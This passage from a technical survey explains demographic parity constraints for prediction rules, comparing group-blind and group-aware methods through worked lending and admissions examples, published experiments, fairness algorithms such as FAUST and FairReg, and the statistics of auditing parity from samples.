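To see why, suppose the groups are equally large and 240 people have the first set of features, 150 from group 1 and 90 from group 2. Another 80 people have the second set, 10 from group 1 and 70 from group 2. The first set has 60 more people from group 1 and the second has 60 more from group 2, so together they contain 160 from each group, and giving all 320 the same prediction satisfies parity. The best common prediction is the average of 70 and 50 weighted by the number of people, (240 × 70 + 80 × 50)/320 = 65. It is closer to 70 because the first set of features reveals less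 about group membership, so it takes three times as many people to produce the same surplus.

The formula is the exact-parity limit of a more general one from Generali Lince and colleagues, who add a penalty λ on the squared Wasserstein distance between the surpluses' outputs. The first person's prediction is then

((1 + λ|d₂|)h₁ + λ|d₁|h₂)/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)),

and the second person's has the same form with the roles exchanged. With λ = 1, the same pair would get 66.7 and 60. As λ grows, both predictions approach 65.

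The group-aware rule is the special case in which the features include the group label. Then |Δ| is 1/p₁ for everyone in group 1 and 1/p₂ for everyone in group 2, and the common output is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂, the weighted average from the group-aware formula.

### Why there is usually no explicit formula

Divol and Gaucher assume that among people with the same non-zero Δ, no single value of η has positive probability. This holds if η and Δ have a joint density, and it ensures that people with the same η and Δ never need different outputs. The entrance test doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the score determines both η and Δ, and only a few scores share any given Δ. An optimal pairing still exists, but it might require a lottery among people with the same score. The theorem also covers only two groups, and Generali Lince and colleagues describe extending it to more groups as an open challenge.

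The hard part is finding the pairing. A group-aware rule can pair people by rank, because everyone in a group has the same |Δ|. For group-blind rules, a pair costs

(h₁ − h₂)²/(|d₁| + |d₂|),

so the best partner depends on Δ as well as η, and no single ranking settles the matter. A computer can solve the problem numerically, but there is generally no closed formula.

A small example shows how pairing by rank can fail. A lender has 600 applicants of four types, and the chance of repayment depends only on the type.

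| Type | Group 1 | Group 2 | Chance of repayment | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 80% | 1 |
| B | 125 | 75 | 70% | 0.5 |
| C | 25 | 75 | 80% | −1 |
| D | 75 | 125 | 10% | −0.5 |

Types A and B each have 50 more people from group 1 than from group 2, and types C and D each have 50 more from group 2 than from group 1. A deterministic group-blind rule can therefore satisfy parity only by treating everyone alike, by treating A the same as C and B the same as D, or by treating A the same as D and B the same as C.

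| Types that share a prediction | A | B | C | D | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.096 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.056 |

The second row pairs the types by rank, which gives the best result possible within Chzhen and Schreuder's family in this example. The third row is about 7% better. (Their construction requires predictions without atoms, but spreading each type's chances over a tiny range would meet that requirement and barely change the figures.) The 200 applicants of type D must share a prediction with either the 100 of type A or the 200 of type B. Sharing with type A produces larger errors for fewer people.

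A group-aware rule would add only 0.015 to the squared error, if it could draw lots among applicants with the same chance of repayment.

### Order within groups

In the most accurate group-blind rule, type A applicants get a prediction of 0.33 and type B applicants get 0.73, although type A applicants are more likely to repay. Both types include members of both groups, so within each group the rule ranks applicants who are less likely to repay above those who are more likely to, which the most accurate group-aware rule never does.

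A rule strictly preserves order if f(x) < f(x′) whenever two members of the same group have η(x) < η(x′). Divol and Gaucher prove that no group-blind rule can both satisfy parity and strictly preserve order, unless η already satisfies parity or some features rule out a group.

To see why, suppose a group-blind rule f did both. Two members of the same group with different η would then get different outputs, so the output would determine η within each group. We could write η(x) = T₁(f(x)) in group 1 and η(x) = T₂(f(x)) in group 2 for some functions T₁ and T₂. Since η(x) and f(x) depend only on the features, and every feature value can occur in both groups, T₁ and T₂ must agree on the outputs that occur. The same function therefore maps f(x) to η(x) in both groups. Since f has the same output distribution in each group, η does too, which means that η already satisfies parity.

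Divol and Gaucher describe order preservation informally with "≤", but their formal definition and proof use "<". The theorem therefore shows only that some people with different values of η must tie or change places. A constant rule satisfies parity and never ranks anyone below a less promising member of the same group, because it gives everyone the same prediction. The cut-off of 40 on the entrance test, which happens to accept the same share of both groups, also keeps this weaker kind of order.

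They also prove that, when no features rule out membership in a group, a yes/no rule that is the most accurate compliant one can harm individuals within a group. If it both adds and removes acceptances relative to the unconstrained decisions, someone loses an acceptance while a less promising member of the same group gains one. The rule can instead only add acceptances or only remove them.

### Guessing the group

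Types A and C are equally likely to repay, but the lender's most accurate group-blind rule predicts 0.33 for A and 0.73 for C. They differ only in the features that indicate their group. The rule never receives the group label but estimates it from these features, so a detail irrelevant to repayment can change a prediction.

The most accurate group-blind rule can hurt the people parity is meant to help. Chzhen and Schreuder had already pointed out that a member of a disadvantaged minority who "looks like" the majority will be treated as part of it. Suppose group 2 is disadvantaged. Its 25 type A members have an 80% chance of repaying, but the rule lowers their prediction to 0.33. It raises the prediction for the 75 type D members of group 1 from 0.10 to 0.33.

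The effect is starker in the entrance test, where the most accurate group-aware rule raises a group 2 member's score from 70 to 85. A group-blind rule has to treat this person like everyone else with a 70, nearly all of whom belong to group 1. The most accurate group-blind rule can pair a 70 only with scores between 37.1 and 56.2, where group 2 is more common. For any of those scores, the formula gives a prediction below 58. Everyone who scores above 56.2 loses points, including the top 11% of group 2.

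The best yes/no rules work in a similar way. Gaucher and colleagues showed in 2023 that the group-blind rule with the fewest errors under parity applies a cut-off that depends on the features. For two groups, it accepts a person when

η(x) ≥ 1/2 + κΔ(x),

where κ is a number that makes the acceptance rates equal. If κ is positive, features typical of group 1 raise the cut-off and features typical of group 2 lower it. The average cut-off over the whole population is still 1/2. Their result covers any number of groups, with a separate term for each.

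Gaucher and colleagues note that guessing each person's group and then applying the group-aware rule to the guess generally violates parity. To accept the top tenth of each group on the entrance test, a group-aware rule uses cut-offs of 72.8 for group 1 and 56.4 for group 2. But the best guess puts everyone who scores above 56.2 in group 1, so nobody placed in group 2 reaches that group's cut-off. Only people who score above 72.8 are accepted, which is 10% of group 1 and about one person in 400,000 from group 2.

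Lipton and colleagues warn that methods of this kind also give designers a reason to collect features that predict the group but not the outcome. Adding a feature can't reduce the accuracy of the most accurate group-blind rule that satisfies parity, because every rule that ignores the feature is still available. If the feature reveals the group, adding it often makes the best such rule more accurate.

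### Experiments on hiring and admissions

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated these effects before the theory was available. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues that uses the group label only in training. The method reduces the correlation between the group and the rule's score, so it only approximates the best rule under parity.

In the first experiment, they simulated 2,000 job candidates, half of them women on average, and used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Men had about 11 years of work experience on average and women about 5. Past hiring depended only on experience, with an even chance of being hired at around ten years. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but greater on average for women. (The formulas printed in the paper give the longer hair and the greater experience to the same group, apparently by mistake, since the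 text and figure describe the design given here.)

An ordinary classifier used experience and matched past decisions 96% of the time, but it selected women at 26% of the rate for men. The method of Zafar and colleagues raised this ratio to 105% by favouring long hair, while accuracy fell to 74%. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and several men with too little experience gained offers because theirs was long.

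Few employers would knowingly use hair length, so the second experiment used real applications from about 9,000 people to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The data covered 11 years and included features such as country of origin, interests and test scores. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. They kept half of the data for testing.

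The features were weak predictors of gender. A model trained to recognise women ranked a random woman above a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the group-blind method turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, and five of those applicants were women, all with features more typical of men. With only five such cases among roughly 4,500 people, the experiment shows that the harm can occur with realistic data, but not that it is common.

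Without any correction, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The group-blind method could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On four of five public data sets, separate cut-offs reached a ratio of about 100% at the group-blind method's accuracy, while the group-blind method's ratios ranged from 69% to 102%. On the fifth, separate cut-offs reached 53% and the group-blind method reached 29%.

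Some of these differences may come from weaknesses in Zafar and colleagues' method. But Lipton and colleagues prove that no group-blind rule can be more accurate than the best group-aware rule with the same acceptance rates. The group-aware rule accepts the most promising people in each group, so any other selection with the same rates replaces some of them with less promising people. The group-aware rule can also still accept everyone in the disadvantaged group who would have been accepted without parity. If no one's features rule out membership in that group, a group-blind rule can do this only by also accepting everyone in the other group who would have been accepted without parity.

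### When the group label is not an option

Chzhen and Schreuder conclude that the simple remedy is to allow a separate rule for each group. Divol and Gaucher reply that group-blind rules remain crucial where group labels are unavailable or unlawful to use. In those cases, the realistic choice may be between a group-blind rule that satisfies parity and one that doesn't.

In a middle case, the designer has an unreliable record of each person's group. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that this record can be one of the features. The more reliable it is, the closer the best rule comes to the group-aware one. This doesn't help if the law also forbids using such a record.

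Whether parity is worth having without the label depends on what it does to the people concerned. If the lender approves or rejects applicants and wants as few wrong decisions as possible, the best rules are:

| Rule | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity: approve A, B and C | 75% | 58% | 20% |
| Parity with the group label | 58% | 58% | 23% |
| Parity without it: approve B and C | 50% | 50% | 30% |

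A lender that can use the group label can satisfy parity by keeping every approval in group 2 and rejecting 50 members of group 1 who have a 70% chance of repaying. The best group-blind rule that satisfies parity rejects everyone of type A, including 25 members of group 2, and approves nobody new. This equalizes the approval rates without making anyone in group 2 better off. Other populations would give different results, and in the hiring experiment many women gained offers. But equal rates alone don't show that a group-blind rule has helped the disadvantaged group, so a designer should also check who gained and who lost.

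### When the best score also gives the best decisions

For group-aware rules, a lender can find the most accurate score under parity and then apply a cut-off to get the best yes/no rule. Divol and Gaucher show that this shortcut doesn't always work for group-blind rules.

Suppose a wrongful approval costs y and a wrongful rejection costs 1 − y, for some y between 0 and 1. Without parity, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repayment is at least y. Under parity, the best group-blind rule approves an applicant when

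η(x) ≥ y + κ(y)Δ(x),

where κ(y) makes the approval rates equal at that value of y. As y rises, the lender becomes stricter and approves a smaller share of applicants, or at least no larger a share.

The problem is nested if an applicant rejected at one value of y is never approved at a higher one. The best score for each applicant is then the highest y at which the yes/no rule would approve them, and thresholding that score at any y gives the best decisions for that y. If the problem is not nested, thresholding the best score gives worse decisions than necessary for at least one y.

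Group-aware problems are always nested under Divol and Gaucher's assumption. Group-blind problems in which |Δ| has one value throughout μ₊ and one value throughout μ₋ are also nested, because they have the same mathematical form. Nestedness can fail when some features reveal the group more clearly than others, as in the lender's case. Under the lenient standard, y = 0.5, the best compliant rule approves types B and C, but under the strict standard, y = 0.7, it approves A and C, so type A applicants are approved only under the strict standard.

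The reason is that κ changes with y. At y = 0.5, κ can be 0.35, which makes the cut-off for type A 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. Type A has an 80% chance of repayment, so the lender rejects it. At y = 0.7, κ can be 0.05, which lowers the cut-off to 0.75, and the lender approves type A. The lender does better to approve the 200 applicants of type B than the 100 of type A when wrongful rejections are expensive, but type A's higher repayment rate matters more than type B's larger numbers when wrongful approvals are expensive.

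The most accurate score gives 0.73 to types B and C and 0.33 to types A and D, so a cut-off of 0.7 approves B and C. These decisions still satisfy parity, but their expected cost is 86, compared with 76 for approving A and C. A lender that knows what its mistakes cost should therefore solve the yes/no problem directly.

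## Learning and checking parity from data

The best rules under parity depend on the distribution of (X, S, Y), but a lender has only a sample of past applicants. It has to learn a rule from that sample and then judge whether the rule satisfies parity in the population. Parity makes learning harder because the constraint gives an algorithm little information about how to improve a rule. Checking is hard because a disparity in the population may not appear in the sample.

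### Surrogates for acceptance rates

Many prediction models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This method doesn't work for acceptance rates. Suppose a rule accepts everyone with a score f(x) above zero, and the sample contains 200 people from each group. A group's acceptance rate then changes by half a percentage point each time one member's score crosses zero. Between these changes the rate is constant, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the parameters.

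Researchers therefore trained models on smoother surrogates. The simplest uses the score itself instead of the decision, so the constraint becomes

E[f(X) | S = 1] = E[f(X) | S = 2].

This surrogate constraint requires only mean parity for the score. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that a classifier can satisfy it perfectly and still be very unfair. Adding a constant to f shifts both groups' average scores equally, so the surrogate gap stays the same even if the acceptance rates change completely. For example, the recentred entrance-test scores satisfy the surrogate constraint at every cut-off, but the acceptance rates are equal only at a cut-off of 55.

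Flexible models can also satisfy the surrogate by changing a few scores. Suppose the sample contains 100 members of group 2, and their average score is 0.2 too low. Adding 20 to the score of one member who is already accepted closes the surrogate gap without changing any decision. In an experiment with 1,000 training records from the Adult census data, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the surrogate constraint had no effect on the actual gap unless they also forced the model to be simple.

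More elaborate surrogates had other problems. One stayed closer to the acceptance rates, but optimizing with it wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Another combined an upper and a lower bound on the gap. On a small artificial data set, no classifier could meet both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, although a gap in acceptance rates can't exceed 1.

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, still uses a convex surrogate R(f), but doesn't rely on it to measure fairness. It keeps the sign of the surrogate gap and minimizes

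training error + λR(f) + a penalty on complexity.

Changing λ moves the solution from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other. Under fairly mild conditions, the actual gap in the population changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero for some λ. Searching for that value gives a classifier that satisfies parity up to sampling error. It may not be the most accurate such classifier, because the surrogate still determines which classifiers the search considers.

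### Turning parity into weighted classification

Another approach leaves the acceptance rates as they are and changes the training examples. Suppose group 1 has the higher acceptance rate, and the lender minimizes the error rate plus λ times the gap. Accepting someone from group 1 then costs an extra λ/p₁, and accepting someone from group 2 saves λ/p₂. With equally large groups and λ = 0.2, each of these amounts is 0.4, which gives the following training weights:

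| Applicant | Target decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | accept | 0.6 |
| Group 1, defaulted | reject | 1.4 |
| Group 2, repaid | accept | 1.4 |
| Group 2, defaulted | reject | 0.6 |

This is an ordinary classification problem with weighted mistakes, so the lender can use standard software. The classifier can be group-blind, because only the weights depend on S. If λ is large enough, some targets flip, so the algorithm learns to reject some members of group 1 who repaid.

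In the earlier example with four types of applicant, the lender approves types A, B and C when λ is small, which make up 75% of group 1 and 58% of group 2. Once λ passes 0.6, rejecting type A becomes optimal in the weighted problem, so the lender approves only B and C, which make up 50% of each group. This is the most accurate group-blind solution under parity.

Sometimes no λ gives equal rates. Suppose that as λ increases, group 1's rate jumps from 6 points above the other group's to 2 points below it. The lender can then choose at random between the classifiers just before and just after the jump, using the first with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾. Randomising makes the constraint linear, so the average gap is ¼ × 6 + ¾ × (−2) = 0.

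Agarwal, Beygelzimer and others developed this approach in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). Kearns and colleagues describe an early version as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other raises the penalty wherever the classifier treats groups unequally. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues extended the approach to numerical predictions by restricting the outputs to a finite grid.

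### A grid of possible outputs

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, built on the grid idea. Their method, which later papers call FairReg, corrects the predictions of an existing model without using the group label at prediction time. If π(y | x) is the probability of giving output y to someone with features x, parity requires

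E[π(y | X) | S = s] = E[π(y | X)]

for every group s and every output y on the grid. These equations are linear in π, and so is the expected squared error.

Restricting predictions to a grid reduces accuracy only slightly. A grid of 101 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 has a spacing of 0.02, so rounding the best compliant rule's predictions to the nearest value changes each one by at most 0.01. Rounding also preserves parity, because it applies the same function to everybody's prediction. But a finer grid adds constraints, and the linear program can become too large to solve.

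Chzhen and colleagues therefore add a small term that favors spreading each person's probability over several outputs. With 101 values, this adds at most ln(101)/β to the squared error, where β is chosen by the designer. If β is 1,000, the limit is about 0.005. The added term gives the solution an explicit form, in which an output is less likely the farther it is from η(x) and the larger its penalty. If too many members of group 1 receive an output, its penalty rises for people whose features suggest they belong to group 1.

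The algorithm learns these values from one person's features at a time. It needs estimates of η and of the group probabilities beforehand, but this step does not use outcomes or group labels, so a bank could use current applicants whose loans have years to run. The guaranteed limits on error and disparity both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving them takes four times as many steps. A drawback is that the finished rule is randomised, so two people with identical features can get different predictions.

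### Matching people by prediction and group signal

FAUST, the method of Generali Lince and colleagues (2026), avoids the grid by using the theory of the most accurate group-blind rule. In that theory, the best output depends only on η(x), the prediction without parity, and Δ(x), which measures how strongly the features point to one group. FAUST estimates the rule in five steps:

1. Estimate η and the probability of each group with standard methods, and compute Δ for everyone in the sample.
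2. Separate people with positive Δ from people with negative Δ, and weight each person by |Δ|. The two weighted samples approximate the surpluses μ₊ and μ₋.
3. Compute the cost of matching each person in one sample with each person in the other, and find the cheapest overall matching. One person's weight can be split among several partners.
4. Use the formula for a matched pair to give each person a target prediction, averaging over partners if there are several.
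5. Train a random forest to predict these targets from η and Δ, so that the rule also covers new people.

The third step uses the cost

λ(h₁ − h₂)² / (1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two original predictions, d₁ and d₂ are the values of Δ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on disparity. As λ grows, this becomes the cost for exact parity. The matching itself needs group labels but no outcomes.

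### Why guessing the group does not work

Guessing each person's group and applying the group-aware correction to the guess is simpler, but it can violate parity even when the designer knows all the distributions, as the entrance test showed. Generali Lince and colleagues give two more counterexamples.

In one of them, the best guess is that everyone in the upper half of the scale belongs to group 2, so they all get the same correction. This leaves the disparity among them unchanged, and 50% of group 2 but 25% of group 1 receive an output of at least 0.625.

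In the other example, a rule satisfies parity between the guessed groups, but 40% of one true group and 60% of the other receive outputs between 0.3 and 0.55. An auditor who lacks group labels and checks the guessed groups instead could therefore approve a rule with a gap of 20 percentage points between the true groups.

The failure can be almost complete on real data. In a test on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute, correcting predictions by each person's guessed group left 85% of the original Wasserstein distance W₂. Averaging the two groups' corrections, weighted by each person's group probabilities, increased the distance by 10%. FAUST reduced it to 7% of its original value.

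### Tests on law students and communities

Generali Lince and colleagues compared FAUST with FairReg and FRAPPÉ, an earlier method that trains a small neural network to add a correction to an existing model's predictions. One test used 20,649 student records from 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades, with white and non-white students as the groups. Another used data on 1,994 American communities to predict violent crime, with the communities grouped by whether their largest racial group was white.

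The table shows each method's results with full parity as the target, as multiples of the values for an unconstrained linear model. The largest rate gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

| Method | Law: squared error | Law: W₂ | Law: largest rate gap | Crime: squared error | Crime: W₂ | Crime: largest rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
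| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| FAUST, group-blind | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Correction by guessed group | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| FAUST with the group label | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

FAUST did clearly better than FairReg on Wasserstein distance but not on the largest rate gap, probably because FairReg constrains the share of people who get each output, while FAUST takes account of how far apart the outputs are. The difference in error on the crime data is smaller than the variation between random splits. In a separate comparison on the same data, FairReg had a slightly lower error than FAUST, 0.043 against 0.045.

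The law-school data are a weak test of accuracy, because a constant prediction has a squared error of 0.0101, compared with about 0.009 for the unconstrained model. FRAPPÉ did worse than the constant, which Generali Lince and colleagues attribute to unstable training when the penalty is high. On the crime data, the squared error was 0.022 for the unconstrained model, 0.055 for a constant prediction and 0.045 for FAUST, so FAUST kept less than a third of the unconstrained model's improvement over the constant.

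FAUST was 28 times as fast as FairReg on the crime data (0.35 seconds against 9.84), but only 3.6 times as fast on the law-school data. FRAPPÉ took less than a third of a second on both. FAUST's matching step takes about 13 seconds for 10,000 people and 45 minutes for 50,000, but splitting the sample into batches solves this problem. For 200,000 simulated people in batches of 500, matching took about four seconds, with almost the same error as batches of 10,000.

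Noise in the estimated group probabilities mainly left more disparity, while noise in the outcome predictions mainly reduced accuracy. A lender that monitors only accuracy could therefore fail to notice that its model of group membership is poor.

FAUST's error also rose sharply in simulations where the groups barely differed. Under exact parity, its predictions collapsed towards the overall average, even though the original predictions nearly satisfied parity. The theory helps explain this, because halving everyone's Δ doesn't change which group-blind rules satisfy exact parity. The best of those rules can therefore stay just as far from η as the groups become more alike, and η itself complies only when the difference disappears completely. A lender in this position would do better to allow a small violation, because with a fixed λ the corrections shrink along with Δ.

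### Average predictions and continuous attributes

FAUST handles two groups, and FairReg handles any finite number. Neither directly covers a sensitive attribute such as age, or a profile made up of several percentages. Petrulionyte and colleagues (2026) address these cases for mean parity by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute A.

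The penalty depends on the conditional mean h(a) = E[f(X) | A = a], which is unknown and changes whenever training changes f. An earlier method estimated it on a grid with 18 values per attribute, which has 324 points for two attributes but 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, for ten. Just storing the coordinates for a batch of 200 people would take about 28.6 petabytes of memory.

Petrulionyte and colleagues instead train a second neural network to predict the first network's current outputs from A. The two networks take turns. The second updates its estimate of h, and then the first adjusts its predictions for accuracy and parity. The fairness part of the adjustment has a simple form,

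2α E[(h(A) − μ) ∂f(X)],

where α is the weight on the penalty, μ is the overall average prediction, and ∂f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the model's parameters. Training therefore lowers predictions for people whose profiles have above-average predictions and raises them for people whose profiles have below-average ones. This version is called FBO. A variant called ITD calculates the adjustment by tracing how several training steps of the second network respond to changes in the first.

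They tested both versions on 21 data sets with 11 random splits each. For each limit on DPVar, they counted how often each method had the lowest error of those that met it. ITD did so most often under strict, medium and loose limits. FBO came second under the strict and loose limits, even though both methods used only half of the training outcomes to fit the predictions. However, the "sensitive" attributes in these data sets were ordinary numerical columns, chosen because they helped predict the outcome and could be partly inferred from other columns.

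The crime data was a more realistic test, with ten attributes describing each community's race, age, immigration and English proficiency. FBO and ITD did well on it, but an older penalty that detects only linear relationships also did well over most of the range. The new methods are most useful when average predictions vary nonlinearly with the attribute. In a simulation built to have such a pattern, FBO came close to the best possible trade-off, while the linear penalties could not detect the disparity.

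Checking the result also requires an estimate of h. If that estimate is too crude to capture how predictions vary with A, DPVar will look smaller than it is. Petrulionyte and colleagues fit h on one half of the test data and measure DPVar on the other, but they acknowledge that h can be hard to estimate when A has many components.

### What a sample can certify

No finite sample can prove exact parity, because a tiny disparity in the population would produce almost the same data. A sample can only show that the disparity is probably below some limit. For a yes/no rule, the standard error of the measured gap is

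√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the acceptance rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With acceptance rates near 50% and 1,000 people from each group, the 95% margin is about 4.4 percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point takes about 19,200 people from each group. The smaller group matters most: a sample of 1,900 people from one group and 100 from the other has a margin of about 10 points.

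Checking every cut-off at once takes more data. With samples of 1,000 people from each group, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the estimated Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance at about 9.4 points with 95% confidence. These figures apply to a random sample that the designer did not use to build the rule. The auditor must also know each person's group, so an organization that uses a group-blind rule still needs group labels for some people to check it.

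Some measures, such as total variation distance, are harder to estimate. If scores have many decimals, two samples will usually share no exact values, so the distance between them is 1 even if the populations are identical. Auditors therefore have to group scores into bins first. Generali Lince and colleagues found that finer bins gave larger distances, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

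### How much accuracy estimation costs

Parity can reduce accuracy even when the designer knows the whole distribution. Estimating the rule from a sample can reduce it further. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, studied this extra loss for yes/no rules that may use the group label. Such a rule needs a separate cut-off for each group, and a sample gives only approximate cut-offs. They derived a lower bound on the worst-case extra loss of any method, and gave a method whose loss shrinks at the same rate as the bound as the sample grows. Estimating the cut-offs adds to the loss only when the limit on disparity is tight enough to change them.

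Zeng and colleagues ran their method on the Adult dataset 1,000 times for each limit on the gap. When they allowed no gap, the average gap was 0.8 percentage points and accuracy was 79.1%. When they allowed a gap of up to 10 points, the average gap was 9.6 points and accuracy was 80.5%.

Fukuchi (2025) proved a more general result for numerical predictions in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*. It covers group-aware rules and suggests fitting the best ordinary predictor on half of the data, then using the other half to learn how to move each group's predictions to the barycenter. The worst-case error, measured as the distance from the most accurate compliant rule, combines the error of ordinary prediction, which no fair method can avoid, with the error from estimating the corrections.

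The corrections are functions of a single number, the original prediction, so they are often easier to learn than the predictor itself. When the inputs are images or text, the error of ordinary prediction usually dominates, so parity does not slow the overall rate of learning. In 2020, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues could not show that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Fukuchi's later result allows faster rates when the corrections are smooth.

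This supports the common practice of training an ordinary model first and correcting it afterwards. But the rule is guaranteed only to approach parity as every group's sample grows. The bound on the remaining disparity is also weaker when one group has little weight. With two groups, the bound is five times as large when the smaller group has a weight of 2% as when the weights are equal.

There is no equally complete result for group-blind rules. FairReg has finite-sample guarantees, but they depend on good estimates of η and the group probabilities. Generali Lince and colleagues expect FAUST to learn quickly because it works with only two numbers per person, but leave the proof to future work.

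### Bias towards the majority group

A small group makes parity harder to check and can also affect the rule that is learned. In *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-Based Fair Learning Algorithms*, Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) analysed methods that add a parity penalty during training. They found that data dominated by one group can bias the decisions towards that group.

The earlier example of a bank with perfect foresight shows how this can happen. When group 2 makes up 10% of applicants, the most accurate compliant rule approves 50% of each group. This matches the majority's repayment rate, so all the errors fall on the minority. A parity check would not detect the problem because the measured disparity is zero.

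Lei and colleagues propose training the rule to perform well under a range of possible group sizes, rather than only the sizes in the data. In the extreme case where any mix of groups is possible, the bank would minimize the larger of the two groups' error rates. It would approve 40% of each group and make the wrong decision for 10% of each. The overall error rate would rise from 2% to 10%, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy for the majority to give up.

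### Auditing many subgroups

Every additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of subgroups to check. Kearns and colleagues proved in 2018 that the main obstacle to checking them all is computation rather than data. Their measure weights each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so small subgroups need less precise estimates. The data required grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies the number of subgroups by 1,024 but only about doubles the data needed.

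Finding the worst-treated subgroup is a learning problem in disguise. Let D be 1 if the rule accepts a person, and let g be 1 if the person belongs to a certain subgroup. The share of the population times the gap is

|P(g = 1)P(D = 1) − P(g = 1, D = 1)|,

which is the size of the covariance between membership and acceptance. An auditor who wants the largest violation is therefore looking for the subgroup whose membership best predicts the rule's decisions.

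In the earlier example, the rule accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Black women make up a quarter of the population, and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the violation is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Predicting that the rule rejects black women and accepts everyone else is right 75% of the time. More generally, if a rule accepts half the population and a subgroup with a below-average acceptance rate has a violation of v, predicting rejection for that subgroup and acceptance for everyone else is right with probability 1/2 + 2v.

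Kearns and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Weak agnostic learning means finding a function in a given class that predicts better than chance whenever one exists, without assuming that any function in the class predicts perfectly. This is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes ("black and female and over 40"), so no efficient method is likely to find every violation in every population.

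But many methods learn well in practice even though their success is hard to guarantee in theory, and the equivalence holds separately for each data set. If logistic regression can predict a rule's decisions from the protected attributes, it can also find a subgroup that the rule treats differently. If it finds none, the method may simply have been too weak.

The same idea leads to a training method in which a learner chooses a classifier, an auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and each responds to the average of the other's past choices. Unlike Agarwal and others' method, this one doesn't require a separate penalty for every subgroup. Kearns and colleagues used it on the crime data with 18 protected attributes, and learned classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups while keeping useful accuracy. They proved that a slower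 version finds a nearly optimal solution in a reasonable number of steps, given a method that solves each learning problem.
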